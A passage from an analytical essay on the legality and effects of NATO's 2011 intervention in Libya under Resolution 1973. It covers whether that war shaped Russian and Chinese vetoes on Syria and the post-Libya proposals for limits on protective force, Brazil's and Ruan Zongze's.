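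On 23 August, with rebels still fighting for control of Tripoli, NATO's governing council restated its conditions for ending the mission. Civilians had to be safe without NATO's protection, an outside body such as a stabilisation force had to be able to keep order, and both government and rebel forces had to observe a ceasefire and return to designated places. On 21 September, NATO and its partners extended the mission for up to 90 days.

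NATO did not need the full 90 days. On 27 October the Security Council voted unanimously to end the authority in paragraph 4 on 31 October, and NATO stopped that day, eleven days after Gaddafi's death. No outside stabilisation force had arrived and the militias had not returned to barracks. Fox had come home from Tripoli that month worried that nobody would control them. NATO's stated conditions therefore do not explain the timing well. Gaddafi's death and the fall of his last stronghold explain it better.

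### What did paragraph 4 permit?

Phinney reports that the air commanders themselves struggled to work out the limits of their mandate. Lawyers and governments divided, broadly, between two readings.

On the broad reading, civilians remained "under threat of attack" as long as the government that had attacked them could do so again. The wording supports this reading because it let states act before an attack and set no deadline. The Council had also ruled out an occupation force without mentioning regime change, and supporters of the broad reading could take this as a sign that it wanted no other limit. Removing Gaddafi would then be lawful if protecting civilians required it.

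On the narrow reading, the mandate covered particular populated areas facing attack, and it lapsed in each place once the attack stopped. "Necessary" limited states to measures that would protect those areas. The Council also envisaged a dialogue leading to political reform, which makes little sense if it had authorised states to destroy one of the parties. The resolution's silence about regime change proves little on this view, because the Charter already protects a state's political independence and the Council would presumably have said so if it meant to set that protection aside.

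No court was going to choose between the two readings. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo that interpreting a Council resolution may involve looking at members' statements when they adopted it, related resolutions and later practice. The statements of 17 March favour China and Russia's reading, since the sponsors stressed that they only wanted to protect civilians. Later practice is more mixed evidence. In September, with Tripoli already in rebel hands, China and Russia voted for Resolution 2009, which NATO read as reaffirming its mandate. But they may have been responding to the situation in Libya by then, and voting for a resolution that set up a UN mission there is weak evidence that they approved of the war.

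The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Libya* (2016) observed that if the urgent aim was to protect Benghazi, the coalition had achieved it in less than a day. But government forces were also shelling Misrata, and the resolution protected civilians throughout Libya. At its strictest, the narrow reading would have ended the mandate on 20 March and left civilians in Misrata exposed to attacks the resolution was meant to prevent.

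The broad reading is too permissive. Hardly any government that has attacked its own population could prove it would not do so again, so nearly every protective mandate would also authorise regime change. It is very unlikely that the five abstaining states meant to allow that, or that South Africa and Nigeria meant to vote for it.

The mandate fell somewhere between the two. It allowed force as long as that force had a real connection with an identifiable population in danger. By that test, NATO was entitled to fight on after Benghazi, and many of its strikes on command centres through the spring and summer are defensible. Supplying weapons to the mountain villages is a close call. Helping the rebels capture Sirte is much harder to justify, because their assault endangered the residents. The refusal to press the rebels into a ceasefire also counts against NATO, since a settlement might have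 protected civilians with less force. China and Russia therefore had a good case by the last two months of the war that NATO had exceeded its mandate, but their case was weaker when they first made the accusation in March.

### How protecting Benghazi led to removing Gaddafi

Richards gave the committee the clearest account of how the aim changed. The British military plan began with evacuating British citizens and others from Libya. The second phase was to stop Benghazi from falling. Richards and his staff had planned a pause after that, perhaps with a ceasefire, so that politicians could try to negotiate. If Gaddafi still threatened civilians, the bombing could start again. Britain's allies did not accept the pause, and it got little attention in London because events were moving fast. The plan went on to regime change and then to stabilising the country.

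Richards heard people start talking about Gaddafi even during the evacuation. While the coalition was defending Benghazi, an "increasingly influential set of people" argued that protecting civilians properly meant getting rid of him. Richards asked what they would do once he had gone, and most of his colleagues rather ignored the question. By April, he said, "we were all focused on regime change".

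The shift from protecting civilians to regime change can be explained without assuming that anyone lied about wanting to protect people. The coalition had stopped a column of tanks outside Benghazi, but the army that sent it still existed and was attacking Misrata. Bombing that army near every threatened town would have taken more aircraft than NATO had, and government troops soon learned to hide and to drive ordinary Toyotas. It made military sense to attack command headquarters, and after that Gaddafi himself came to look like the real source of the danger. Once Western leaders had decided this, they no longer believed that a ceasefire that left him in office would keep civilians safe, because he could use the delay to rearm.

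The alliance with the rebels also pushed NATO towards regime change. The rebels supplied the ground forces that NATO lacked, and they had wanted Gaddafi gone before NATO intervened. Kuperman adds that governments justify a humanitarian war by demonising the regime they are fighting, which later makes it awkward to accept a settlement that leaves the regime any power. Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy would have found it difficult to negotiate with Gaddafi after publishing their article.

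This pattern could recur whenever an intervening state defines its aim as ending a threat. A threat requires both the ability and the willingness to do harm, and outsiders can't verify willingness. So they tend to target the ability, which for a government includes its whole army and chain of command. A fixed end date, or a pause that someone other than the attackers could enforce, might have interrupted this in Libya. Resolution 1973 provided neither, and Richards could not secure a pause from inside the alliance.

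His testimony also bears on whether Western leaders planned to remove Gaddafi all along. Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy clearly wanted him gone, since each had called for him to go before the Council voted. But a plan to overthrow him would be unlikely to include a pause for negotiations. Fox said that there was at one point a proposal to consider partitioning Libya instead of moving on Tripoli, and that the British military were reluctant to become heavily involved at all. On 28 March Obama told Americans that broadening the mission to include regime change would be a mistake. The parliamentary committee concluded that by the summer of 2011 a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change", without a strategy for what would follow.

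"Drift" is probably the right word for Britain, though it may not be for France. Richards and Fox were remembering events almost five years later, with reputations to protect, and neither could speak for Paris. Both said the French were the keener partner. Fox learned of the first French strikes only after they had happened, and Richards said they came four hours earlier than the British expected. The committee was examining British policy and could not call French ministers, so its finding does not establish what Sarkozy intended.

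### Did the war save lives?

NATO's bombs killed relatively few civilians for a campaign of that length. In a 2012 study of eight air strikes, Human Rights Watch counted at least 72 civilian deaths. A UN commission of inquiry looked into twenty strikes and found that five had killed a total of 60 civilians and injured 55. The two counts can't be added together because they include many of the same deaths. Both are minimums, since each team examined only a small part of the campaign. Still, the UN commission judged the bombing highly precise. Phinney says NATO's governing council had ordered that strikes cause no civilian casualties, and describes one crew steering a laser-guided bomb away after a civilian approached the target.

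The larger dispute is over how many people died because NATO prolonged the war. Kuperman (2013), in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?*, estimates that the intervention multiplied the death toll by seven to ten. By mid-March, he says, about 1,000 people had died, Gaddafi had regained most of the country and the rebels were fleeing towards Egypt. His estimate assumes that, without NATO, the government would have taken Benghazi and ended the war about six weeks after it began. Instead, the war lasted until October and killed at least 7,000 more people.

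The calculation depends on the claim that there would have been no massacre in Benghazi. Kuperman points to towns the government had already recaptured, including Ajdabiya and Zawiya, where he says no bloodbath followed. His other main evidence is Human Rights Watch's figures for Misrata. Of the 949 people wounded there in the first seven weeks, only 30 were women or children. He takes this to mean that the army was aiming at fighters. In the same period, 257 people died in the city of 400,000.

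These figures count against the most extreme predictions, but they show less than Kuperman claims. Men who are not fighting are civilians, and they may have been more likely than women and children to be out on the streets. The first seven weeks in Misrata also run into April, so for more than two of them coalition aircraft were attacking the army whose restraint he is measuring. Gaddafi might have treated Benghazi, the seat of the rebellion, more harshly than he had treated Ajdabiya. The UN commission's report also does not support Kuperman's view that the government never deliberately targeted civilians, since it found that Gaddafi's forces had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity.

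The total death toll is also uncertain. In January 2013 the new Libyan government estimated that about 4,700 people had died on the rebel side and another 2,100 were missing, and it thought government losses were similar. That would make perhaps 11,500 in all, far fewer than the tens of thousands that rebel officials had claimed during the war. Most of these people were probably fighters, so the total doesn't directly measure whether NATO protected civilians.

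The war's defenders start from almost the same number of early deaths as Kuperman but draw the opposite conclusion. Jeangène Vilmer, a French scholar, writes in *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016) that at least 1,000 people had died by the eve of the intervention. He notes that the Organisation of the Islamic Conference had spoken of a humanitarian catastrophe and that the African Union had denounced Gaddafi's use of force. He takes this as evidence of how much danger people were in, whereas Kuperman thinks the death toll would have stayed about that low if NATO had not intervened. They disagree about what Gaddafi would have done next, which a count of earlier deaths cannot settle.

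Cameron said he had prevented a genocide, according to Middle East Eye. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee did not believe the evidence showed that even a massacre had been planned. It relied partly on two Libya specialists, George Joffé and Alison Pargeter, who thought governments had overstated the danger (*Oral evidence*, 2015). According to DW's *David Cameron blamed for flawed Libya intervention*, the MPs found that the British government had produced no credible evidence of a direct threat to civilians. Crispin Blunt, the committee's chairman, said political engagement might have protected civilians and changed the regime at a lower cost.

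The committee had the benefit of hindsight. Richards told it that the intelligence at the time suggested Benghazi was about to fall, that Gaddafi had made bloodthirsty threats, and that ministers talked a great deal about Srebrenica. Even a small chance of tens of thousands of deaths can justify acting. That argument supports the first strikes much better than seven months of war, because after Benghazi the coalition had time to find out more and to test the ceasefire offers.

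Other defenders, including the American writer Shadi Hamid, compare Libya with Syria, where the government survived and the war killed far more people. They suggest that without NATO, Libya would have followed the same course. An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, concedes that the rebels might have held out but argues that the fighting would probably not have reached Syrian levels. It estimates that people would have kept dying at roughly the 2011 rate, about a fifth of Syria's annual toll. It also notes that outside powers intervened in Syria on the rebels' side, which makes Syria a poor example of what happens when the West stays out.

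The war probably killed more people in 2011 than a quick government victory would have, unless Gaddafi had carried out a massacre in Benghazi or the rebels had fought on for years. Either was possible. Kuperman assumes neither would have happened when he estimates that the war multiplied deaths by seven to ten, so his figure is better understood as the increase in deaths if his scenario is right.

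Later events made judgments of the intervention harsher. NATO officials hailed it as a "model intervention" in 2012, but Helal (2017) wrote of "The Libyan Debacle". Kuperman blames the intervention for the spread of Gaddafi's weapons and for the war in Mali, where Tuareg soldiers who had served him launched a rebellion after he fell. Others judge the war separately from its aftermath. Mulcaire (2014), in *Libya*, praises Christopher Chivvis's book *Toppling Qaddafi* for endorsing the intervention without endorsing R2P, and calls the intervention good but not a model. Richards considered the campaign a tactical success but said that once it was over, the allies failed to use what they had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. Fox recalled offering the new leaders in Tripoli help with a law to put the militias under central control, and said they made a big mistake by never accepting.

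## Did Libya cause the vetoes on Syria?

Syrians began protesting against their president, Bashar al-Assad, in March 2011, the month the bombing of Libya started, and his forces shot at them. The Security Council did far less than it had done about Gaddafi. Its members took until 3 August to agree on a presidential statement, which needs every member's consent and is not binding. When the Council's European members proposed a resolution in October, China and Russia vetoed it, and they went on vetoing drafts on Syria for years. Diplomats and commentators often blame Libya for this. They argue that NATO turned a mandate to protect civilians into regime change, so China and Russia refused to risk a repeat. Russia's government said much the same. But none of the early drafts they vetoed would have authorised force.

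### What the drafts would have done

The draft resolution of 4 October 2011 condemned "grave and systematic human rights violations" and demanded that the Syrian authorities stop using force against civilians. It also called for the release of political prisoners and a political process led by Syrians. After 30 days, the Council would have reviewed the situation and considered its options, "including measures under Article 41". Article 41 covers sanctions but not force, and even sanctions would have needed another vote. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011), nine members voted for the draft, China and Russia voted against, and Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. Nine votes is the minimum needed to pass a resolution, so the draft would only just have passed without the vetoes.

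At the next vote, on 4 February 2012, the British ambassador put the death toll at about 6,000. Morocco had submitted a draft in support of an Arab League peace plan, and its 19 sponsors included Libya, now under its new government. The draft demanded that all sides stop the violence and that Syria carry out the plan by withdrawing its troops from towns, freeing detainees and allowing peaceful demonstrations. The German ambassador regretted that it contained neither sanctions nor an arms embargo, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *6711th meeting* (2012). Russia and China vetoed the draft, and the other thirteen members voted for it.

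He also denied that the draft called for regime change. The sponsors could say that they were leaving Syria's future to the Syrians, but the League plan they supported urged Assad to give up power, according to *China defends Syria veto, doubts West's intentions*, a Reuters report carried by Arabian Business.

The draft of 19 July 2012 came closest to coercion. In April the Council had sent up to 300 unarmed observers to monitor a ceasefire under the six-point plan of Kofi Annan, by then an international envoy. Fighting had forced them to suspend their work in June. The new draft would have extended their mission by 45 days. Under Chapter VII, it would also have given the government ten days to stop using heavy weapons in populated areas and pull back its troops, and threatened sanctions if it did not. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and South Africa abstained, according to the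 United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012). Guatemala's ambassador pointed out that Article 41, the basis for the threat, excludes armed force.

On 22 May 2014, China and Russia vetoed a French draft that would have referred crimes in Syria to the International Criminal Court. The other thirteen members of the Security Council supported it. In February 2011, both China and Russia had voted to refer Libya to the court.

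The veto list in the United Nations' *Security Council* shows that Russia vetoed 18 drafts on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023, and that China vetoed ten of the same drafts. These counts exclude a 2018 draft on Yemen, which the list puts under the heading "Middle East". Daily Sabah's *Russia's 13 UN Security Council vetoes on Syria* (2019) gives a matching figure for Russia up to September 2019. This was a marked change for China, which had cast only six vetoes on any subject in the four decades before Libya.

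### Russia's case

Medvedev linked Syria to Libya months before there was a draft resolution on Syria to vote on. On 18 May 2011 he said he would not support a resolution on Syria like the one on Libya, because some states had "trampled upon" Resolutions 1970 and 1973, according to Interfax's *Russia will not support UN resolution on Syria*. In June he told the Financial Times that Western countries had turned the Libya mandate into "a scrap of paper to cover up a pointless military operation".

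News reports differed on how far Medvedev had committed himself. The Hindu reported that he would veto any text censuring Syria, even one without economic or military penalties. In The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Opposes UN Vote on Syria* (2011), he strongly suggested Russia would not back any resolution but did not promise a veto. A third report of the interview, *Medvedev opposes Libya-style resolution on Syria*, quotes him as saying other appeals or statements by the Council were possible. Russia then agreed to the August statement, so the milder versions are probably closer to what he meant.

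These remarks came before the October veto, so Russia did not invent the grievance to excuse the veto. They also came before Putin announced, in late September, that he would run for president again, so his return to power cannot explain the grievance. Gaddafi was killed sixteen days after the veto, though some accounts treat his death as the moment when Russia's attitude hardened.

Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, formally linked that veto to Libya when he explained it. He said the Council could not consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience, and he was alarmed that people were calling how NATO had carried out the Libya resolutions a model for the future. In Libya, he said, the demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war and the arms embargo into a naval blockade of the west of the country. The embargo is his better example, because NATO's ships enforced it while France was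 parachuting weapons to the rebels, whereas the civil war had started before the Council demanded a ceasefire.

Three days later Medvedev gave a more specific reason. He said the sponsors had refused to include a Russian clause ruling out foreign military interference, and that this could mean "only one thing": they had not excluded another Libya. The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011) quotes him as adding that the same governments said in private that they understood Syria was not Libya. Medvedev was right about the refusal. South Africa's ambassador, who had no reason to cover for Moscow, also told the Council that the sponsors had rejected language against military intervention.

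Susan Rice, the American ambassador, replied that the text had nothing to do with Libya or military intervention. She called the suggestion a ruse by those who would rather sell arms to the Syrian government than stand with its people. She also said the "vastly watered down" draft did not even mention sanctions. It did not use the word, but it referred to Article 41, which provides for sanctions. Churkin exaggerated when he called the draft an ultimatum, because it committed the Council only to considering its options.

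One worry was that a resolution without force would lead to force, as in Libya, where the Security Council authorized bombing in Resolution 1973 only 19 days after it imposed sanctions in Resolution 1970. But Russia could have accepted the October draft and vetoed any later request for a military mandate. The more serious worry was that Western governments would use force without asking the Council again and claim that earlier resolutions entitled them to, as the United States and Britain had done over Iraq in 2003. This was some reason to oppose the July 2012 draft, which was based on Chapter VII and set a deadline. It was a much weaker reason to oppose the October draft, which did neither.

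A sentence excluding force would have dealt with most of this, and the sponsors would have given up little by adding it. They were unwise to refuse. The added sentence might not have changed Russia's vote, though. Churkin told the Council in October that the problem was a conflict of political approaches, not the acceptability of the wording. Russia and China had prepared a rival draft, centred on sovereignty, non-intervention and dialogue, and he was still offering to work on it.

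The new draft that Russia vetoed in February 2012 is a better test of Medvedev's complaint. Gérard Araud, the French ambassador, said it was "crystal clear" on armed intervention, and Rice said it already more than met other members' concerns about force and sanctions. As sponsors, both had reason to say so, but India's ambassador, who had abstained in October, also noted that the draft did not call for a military option.

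Churkin's reasons had changed too. According to the summary of his speech in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012), he called the draft "unbalanced" and said nobody had proposed a way to end attacks by armed groups. He also accused influential governments of undermining a settlement by calling for regime change. The summary does not mention Libya. These complaints were still partly a response to the Libyan war, in which NATO had helped one side overthrow the other. But they would apply just as well to a peaceful transition in which Assad lost power, and opposing such a transition goes well beyond guarding against another bombing campaign.

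In July Churkin raised the use of force again. He said Russia had explained that it could not accept a Chapter VII text that opened the way to sanctions and military intervention. He also said the sponsors had failed to exclude intervention. Mark Lyall Grant, the British ambassador, called it "irrational" to see the draft as a back door to military action, and noted that the Council adopted many Chapter VII resolutions. But one of them was Resolution 1973, which had authorised force in Libya.

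Outside the Council, Russian commentators mostly explained the February veto as a lesson of Libya, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's *Policy Alert #22* (2012). Fyodor Lukyanov, editor of the journal Russia in Global Affairs, said that the no-fly zone had almost immediately become a regime change operation and that "Russia felt its cooperation had been abused." Many people in Moscow very likely felt this way. It is harder to tell how far the feeling decided Russia's votes, because Russia also had reasons to protect Assad that had nothing to do with Libya.

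### China's case

China's ambassador, Li Baodong, was much less explicit. In the United Nations summary of the October debate, he says that sanctions might make matters worse and that the Council should respect Syria's sovereignty. He calls China's position on non-interference "consistent and firm". He does not mention Libya, although in May he had complained to the Council about attempts at regime change there.

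In February he objected to holding a vote while members were "still seriously divided". The EastWest Institute recorded him as saying that doing so "does not help maintain the unity and authority of the Security Council". The division was between China and Russia on one side and all the other members, which supported the draft, on the other. In July Li said that the draft put pressure on only one party and that its sponsors had taken a "rigid and arrogant approach". He added that China had no self-interest in Syria.

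After the February veto, Chinese newspapers and analysts linked it to Libya. On 6 February the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a commentary under a pen name that it often uses for the government's views on foreign policy. According to Arabian Business, the commentary called Libya "a negative case study" because NATO had abused the resolution and given firepower to one side. Guo Xian'gang, of a government-run think tank in Beijing, made the link more directly. He told Reuters that China had not used its veto on Libya, that Western powers had then gone beyond the mandate, and that China and Russia were "more resolute this time". He said that if the Libyan model worked in Syria, others could apply it again and again.

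Wu Sike, China's special envoy for the Middle East, gave an interview to the state news agency Xinhua the day after the commentary. *Chinese envoy veto aimed at protecting Syria from civil war* (Cole, 2012) reports that Wu wanted to avoid another fiasco like Iraq or Libya. Cole, an American historian, thought this was the first time he had seen either China or Russia cite the invasion of Iraq as a reason to oppose further Western intervention in the region. The People's Daily also cited Iraq and Afghanistan. Chinese officials and writers seem to have seen Libya as the latest in a series of Western regime changes, whereas Medvedev presented it as a betrayal of a particular bargain.

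All of this came after China had been criticised around the world, so it may partly be a defence devised in response. But China's behaviour did change, and Chinese commentators drew attention to the change. *More assertive China* (Ching 2012) quotes the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper with official backing, as saying "That era is gone" about China's old habit of abstaining and so allowing resolutions it strongly opposed.

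*China's Veto on Syria* (Yan, 2012) draws a less principled lesson from Libya. Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, pointed out that China had gained nothing by letting Resolution 1973 pass. Arab governments thanked the West, and Western media called China irresponsible for abstaining and not joining the war. Yan expected a yes vote on Syria to earn no more gratitude. Libya may have caused the veto in this way, but NATO's breach of its mandate plays no part in this explanation. Arab governments would presumably still have thanked the states that did the bombing if NATO had stopped after saving Benghazi.

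Yan also listed what China stood to gain from the veto. He put the partnership with Russia first, and said that Russian support was worth more to China than that of the Arab countries combined, partly because it helped China in East Asia. He thought a continuing crisis in Syria would delay a war over Iran's nuclear program and so protect China's oil supply. Yan was not speaking for the government, and he was trying to persuade readers who thought the veto had been a mistake. Still, his defense of the veto begins with Russia and barely mentions the Charter, which is evidence that principle was not the only consideration.

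### Interests and earlier vetoes

Rice told the Council in February that at least one of the two vetoing states was still delivering weapons to Assad. She meant Russia, which sold Syria most of its arms. Russia also had a small naval facility at the Syrian port of Tartus, its only one in the Mediterranean. These interests would have given Russia a reason to resist sanctions on Syria even without the uprising in Libya. But Libya made them more pressing. Russian exporters had lost a customer there because of the Council's arms embargo, and the rebels who took over owed Russia nothing. Libya could therefore have led Russian officials to oppose Council action on Syria whether they cared about the Charter or only about arms contracts and naval access.

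Russia was also afraid of what might follow Assad. In October Churkin said that parts of the opposition did not hide their extremism and that the collapse of the government could destabilise the region. Russia was fighting an Islamist insurgency in the North Caucasus, so it had a real reason for concern. Fear of an uprising in Russia itself explains less. Large protests broke out in Moscow in December 2011 and may have hardened the government's position before the February vote, but by then Medvedev had been warning against a Syrian resolution for more than six months.

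China had much less to lose in Syria. According to Project Syndicate's *China's Syrian Folly*, no vital Chinese interest was directly at stake, unlike in China's earlier vetoes. In 1997 and 1999, for example, China blocked UN missions in Guatemala and Macedonia, which both recognised Taiwan. China's interests in Syria alone therefore don't explain its votes.

China and Russia were already prepared to block resolutions about how a state treated its own people before NATO intervened in Libya, which counts against the idea that everything changed in 2011. In January 2007 they together vetoed a draft calling on Myanmar's military government to stop attacks on civilians in ethnic minority areas and free political prisoners. In July 2008 they vetoed a draft that would have imposed an arms embargo on Zimbabwe and a travel ban and asset freeze on President Robert Mugabe and his associates. They argued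 in both cases that the situation did not threaten international peace. Neither draft authorised force, and the one on Myanmar did not impose sanctions. Joint vetoes were fairly new even then, since the UN's list shows none between 1990 and 2006.

The 2007 and 2008 vetoes resemble the October 2011 veto more closely than the February 2012 one. The drafts on Myanmar and Zimbabwe each received nine votes, as did the October draft on Syria, and both lacked full regional support. Supporters of the October draft could cite the Arab League's condemnation of the violence, but Lebanon, the Council's only Arab member, abstained. Lebanon is a poor guide to Arab opinion here, given Syria's influence over it. By February the League was pleading for the resolution, and every Council member except China and Russia voted for it. China voted against the League's wishes, although it had cited respect for them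 when it abstained on Libya.

The record from before NATO's war is also mixed. China and Russia voted for the sanctions on Libya in Resolution 1970, although their earlier vetoes on Myanmar and Zimbabwe suggested they would block them. Both governments were evidently willing to put pressure on a ruler they had little reason to protect, especially one who had lost the support of his neighbours and his own ambassadors.

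### How Brazil, India and South Africa voted

Brazil, India and South Africa sat on the Council in 2011. They shared much of the complaint about NATO, but they had far less to lose than Russia did if Assad fell. If anger about Libya was enough to make a government oppose the Syria drafts, these three should have opposed them too.

| Vote | Brazil | India | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, Resolution 1973, 17 March 2011 | Abstained | Abstained | For |
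| Syria, 4 October 2011 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Syria, 4 February 2012 | No longer a member | For | For |
| Syria, 19 July 2012 | No longer a member | For | Abstained |

South Africa's vote in October is the best evidence that NATO's conduct in Libya reduced support for the Syria draft. South Africa had helped pass Resolution 1973, but its ambassador, Baso Sangqu, said that states had abused Council texts and gone far beyond their mandates. He thought the sponsors had designed the measures against Syria "as a prelude to other actions", and he did not want the Council to be part of a hidden agenda for regime change. Churkin made a very similar argument, but South Africa, unlike Russia, had no naval base in Syria to protect.

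India and Brazil gave other reasons. India's ambassador objected to the threat of sanctions and thought the draft did not condemn violence even-handedly, though he also warned against threatening regime change. Brazil's ambassador wanted more time to build support. Both may have had Libya in mind, but neither relied on it the way South Africa did.

Four months later, India and South Africa voted for the Arab League draft, although they still resented what NATO had done in Libya. The death toll had doubled, the League had asked for help, and the sponsors had made concessions on sanctions and, by their own account, on force. Resentment over Libya therefore cannot fully explain why China and Russia vetoed the draft. In July, India even voted for the text under Chapter VII. South Africa abstained because that text threatened the government but not the armed groups.

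The comparison is limited because elected members cannot veto. Once Russia had made clear that it would block the drafts, a yes vote committed India and South Africa to nothing, and they may have been content to see the drafts fail. South Africa had also voted against the drafts on Myanmar and Zimbabwe, so it was wary of such resolutions well before Libya. But it had overcome that wariness to vote for Resolution 1973, and its ambassador explained why the wariness had returned.

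### Would they have vetoed without Libya?

If the Council had never authorised force in Libya, Russia would surely have kept to its old practice and vetoed any resolution to bomb Syria, though in fact nobody proposed one. The votes on Myanmar and Zimbabwe suggest that Russia might well have vetoed sanctions too, since Assad mattered more to it than either of those governments did.

A more useful counterfactual is one in which NATO fought in Libya but stopped once Benghazi and Misrata were safe, with Gaddafi still in office or negotiating his departure. Churkin would have had no Libyan example to cite in October. South Africa would probably have voted for the draft, and India and Brazil might have joined it. China and Russia would have had to veto a resolution with eleven or twelve votes, without being able to say that its sponsors were hiding their real aims. Some governments would find that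 embarrassing enough to abstain. But in February all the other members supported a draft at the Arab League's request, and China and Russia still vetoed it. By then they were willing to be isolated, so citing Libya helped shield them from criticism but was not essential.

The war in Libya hardened Russia's position on Syria. It discredited Medvedev's policy of letting Western states have a mandate and hoping for goodwill in return. It also gave Russia an argument that governments with no stake in Assad found persuasive, at least in October 2011. The draft resolution that month was mild enough that Russia might have abstained if Libya had gone differently, so it is reasonable to call the war a contributing cause of that veto. By February 2012 Russia was opposing almost any outside pressure on Assad to leave, and its interests in Syria explain that better than Libya does.

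Russia consistently opposed coercing Assad's government, with or without force, but it backed some other measures on Syria. It voted to send the observers in April 2012, and in 2013 it supported a resolution on removing Syria's chemical weapons, which the government had agreed to give up.

In the later vetoes, Libya looks more and more like a pretext, where Russia mentioned it at all. In 2014 Russia could perhaps have argued that a referral to the International Criminal Court had been the first step towards war in Libya. That argument did not apply to the French and Spanish text to halt the bombing of Aleppo, which Russia vetoed in October 2016. Russian aircraft had by then been fighting in Syria for a year, and Russia was blocking limits on its own side's campaign. The vetoes of December 2019 and July 2020 concerned the delivery of aid across Syria's borders. China and Russia cast them against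 drafts that all thirteen other members supported, as Security Council Report's *The Security Council Veto* records.

For China, Libya comes closer to being a cause, though it was not sufficient. China usually abstained when it disliked a resolution, and it had little at stake in Syria. Russia's veto was enough to defeat the drafts, so China's negative votes had no legal effect on the result. They make sense only as a message or as a favour to Russia, and the evidence supports both. The People's Daily and Guo described the message, that China would no longer stand aside while Western states remade governments, and Yan described the favour.

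Russia's part in this was probably decisive. China has never vetoed a Syria draft on its own. In October 2016 it abstained on the Aleppo text, and Russia vetoed alone on Syria for the first time, according to *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria*. China also did not join seven of Russia's later vetoes. Without Libya, China might have gone back to abstaining in February 2012, because the Arab League strongly wanted the resolution. But if Russia had abstained, China would very likely have done the same, whatever it thought of NATO.

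## What conditions on protective force were proposed after Libya?

Brazil, which had abstained on Resolution 1973, shared much of the criticism of NATO but also wanted rules for future interventions. A Chinese scholar at a state think tank later proposed stricter conditions. Russia stated its conditions piecemeal, in speeches and explanations of its votes.

### Brazil's "responsibility while protecting"

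Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, raised the idea of "responsibility while protecting" at the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2011, two weeks before the first veto on Syria. She said that force must always be a last resort, and that people talked a great deal about the responsibility to protect, "yet we hear little about responsibility while protecting" (translation from *Brazil´s Responsibility while Protecting*). According to *Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur* (Benner 2013), a group of young diplomats in the foreign ministry quickly drafted a concept paper. Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, the Brazilian ambassador, presented it to the Security Council on 9 November and sent it to the Secretary-General as a letter.

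The letter noted a growing perception that states might misuse R2P for other ends, such as regime change. To prevent this, Brazil wanted states to exhaust all peaceful means before using force. The Security Council would have to authorise any military action, or in exceptional circumstances the General Assembly could do so under "Uniting for Peace", a 1950 procedure for when a veto blocks the Council. Any authorisation would have legal, operational and time limits. Force could never cause more harm than it was authorised to prevent. The Council would also need better ways to monitor how states interpreted its resolutions, and would have to hold those states accountable.

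Western governments objected most to Brazil's statement that R2P's three pillars must follow a strict political and chronological sequence. Ban Ki-moon's 2009 report had said there was no set sequence. A government can kill many people while diplomats work through peaceful options, as the massacre at Srebrenica, which took only days, shows. Brazil's foreign minister, Antonio Patriota, held a debate on the proposal at UN headquarters on 21 February 2012, and Brazil later explained that it had meant a logical order rather than a rigid timetable. But the summary that the Brazilian government (2012) published before the debate still included the need to exhaust all peaceful means.

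Brazil's rule on harm is difficult to apply because nobody can predict how many deaths a war will cause or prevent. Garwood-Gowers (2015), in *China's “Responsible Protection” Concept*, cites the R2P scholar Alex Bellamy, who calls proportionality "impossible to calculate with any degree of precision" before the fighting starts and subjective even afterwards. The Libyan case supports his view, since Kuperman and his critics still disagree about whether NATO saved lives there. The rule might at least have made the sponsors of a war estimate its harm before the vote.

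Lawyers separate the rules on when states may go to war from the rules on how they must fight, so that both sides owe civilians the same protection whoever is in the right. Brazil mixed the two sets of rules, which *The Responsibility to Protect and the Responsibility While Protecting* considers potentially harmful to both. The danger seems small if the Council writes the limits on force into a particular mandate. Resolution 1973 already contained one such limit, the ban on an occupation force, without changing the ordinary law of war.

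Some European governments were hostile to Brazil's proposal, but Portugal (2012), which had voted for Resolution 1973, thought it merited attention. Portugal compared it to "smart sanctions", the targeted measures meant to make the use of sanctions more responsible. The comparison is encouraging for Brazil because targeted sanctions became normal Council practice.

Brazil could no longer press for its conditions when Council members drafted a mandate, because its term ended seven weeks after the letter. Benner was among those who criticised Brazil for failing to keep promoting the idea. By September 2012 Brazil also seems to have dropped the General Assembly exception, according to Garwood-Gowers. Brazil kept some of the thinking in its own diplomacy. In an R2P debate two years later, Brazil (2014) argued that a hasty resort to force often does more harm than good, and that the first consideration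 should be "not making matters worse".

### Ruan Zongze's "responsible protection"

On 15 March 2012, less than six weeks after China's second veto on Syria, Ruan Zongze published an article in China Daily. He was vice-president of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. He called R2P, as practised in Libya, "the pursuit of hegemony in the name of humanity", but he did not want China to reject it. He cited Brazil's proposal and listed six elements of what he called "responsible protection". A longer version followed in June. Most of the elements had appeared in Brazil's letter or in the 2001 report of Evans and Sahnoun's commission, which first set out R2P, but Ruan usually made them stricter.

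Ruan proposed that an intervention should protect innocent civilians and regional peace and stability, "rather than specific political factions or armed forces". The commission had said the main purpose should be to halt or avert human suffering, but accepted that interveners might have other motives too. Brazil wanted states to stick to the objectives the Council had set. Ruan's condition is aimed more directly at NATO's help for the Libyan rebels. Because he includes regional stability, opponents of an intervention can also argue that rescuing people in one country may unsettle its neighbours.

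Ruan allowed only the Security Council to authorise intervention, which would let any permanent member block a rescue. The commission preferred the Council but suggested that the General Assembly or a regional organisation might act if the Council failed to. It also warned that if the Council did nothing, states might go ahead without it. Brazil at first kept the General Assembly option.

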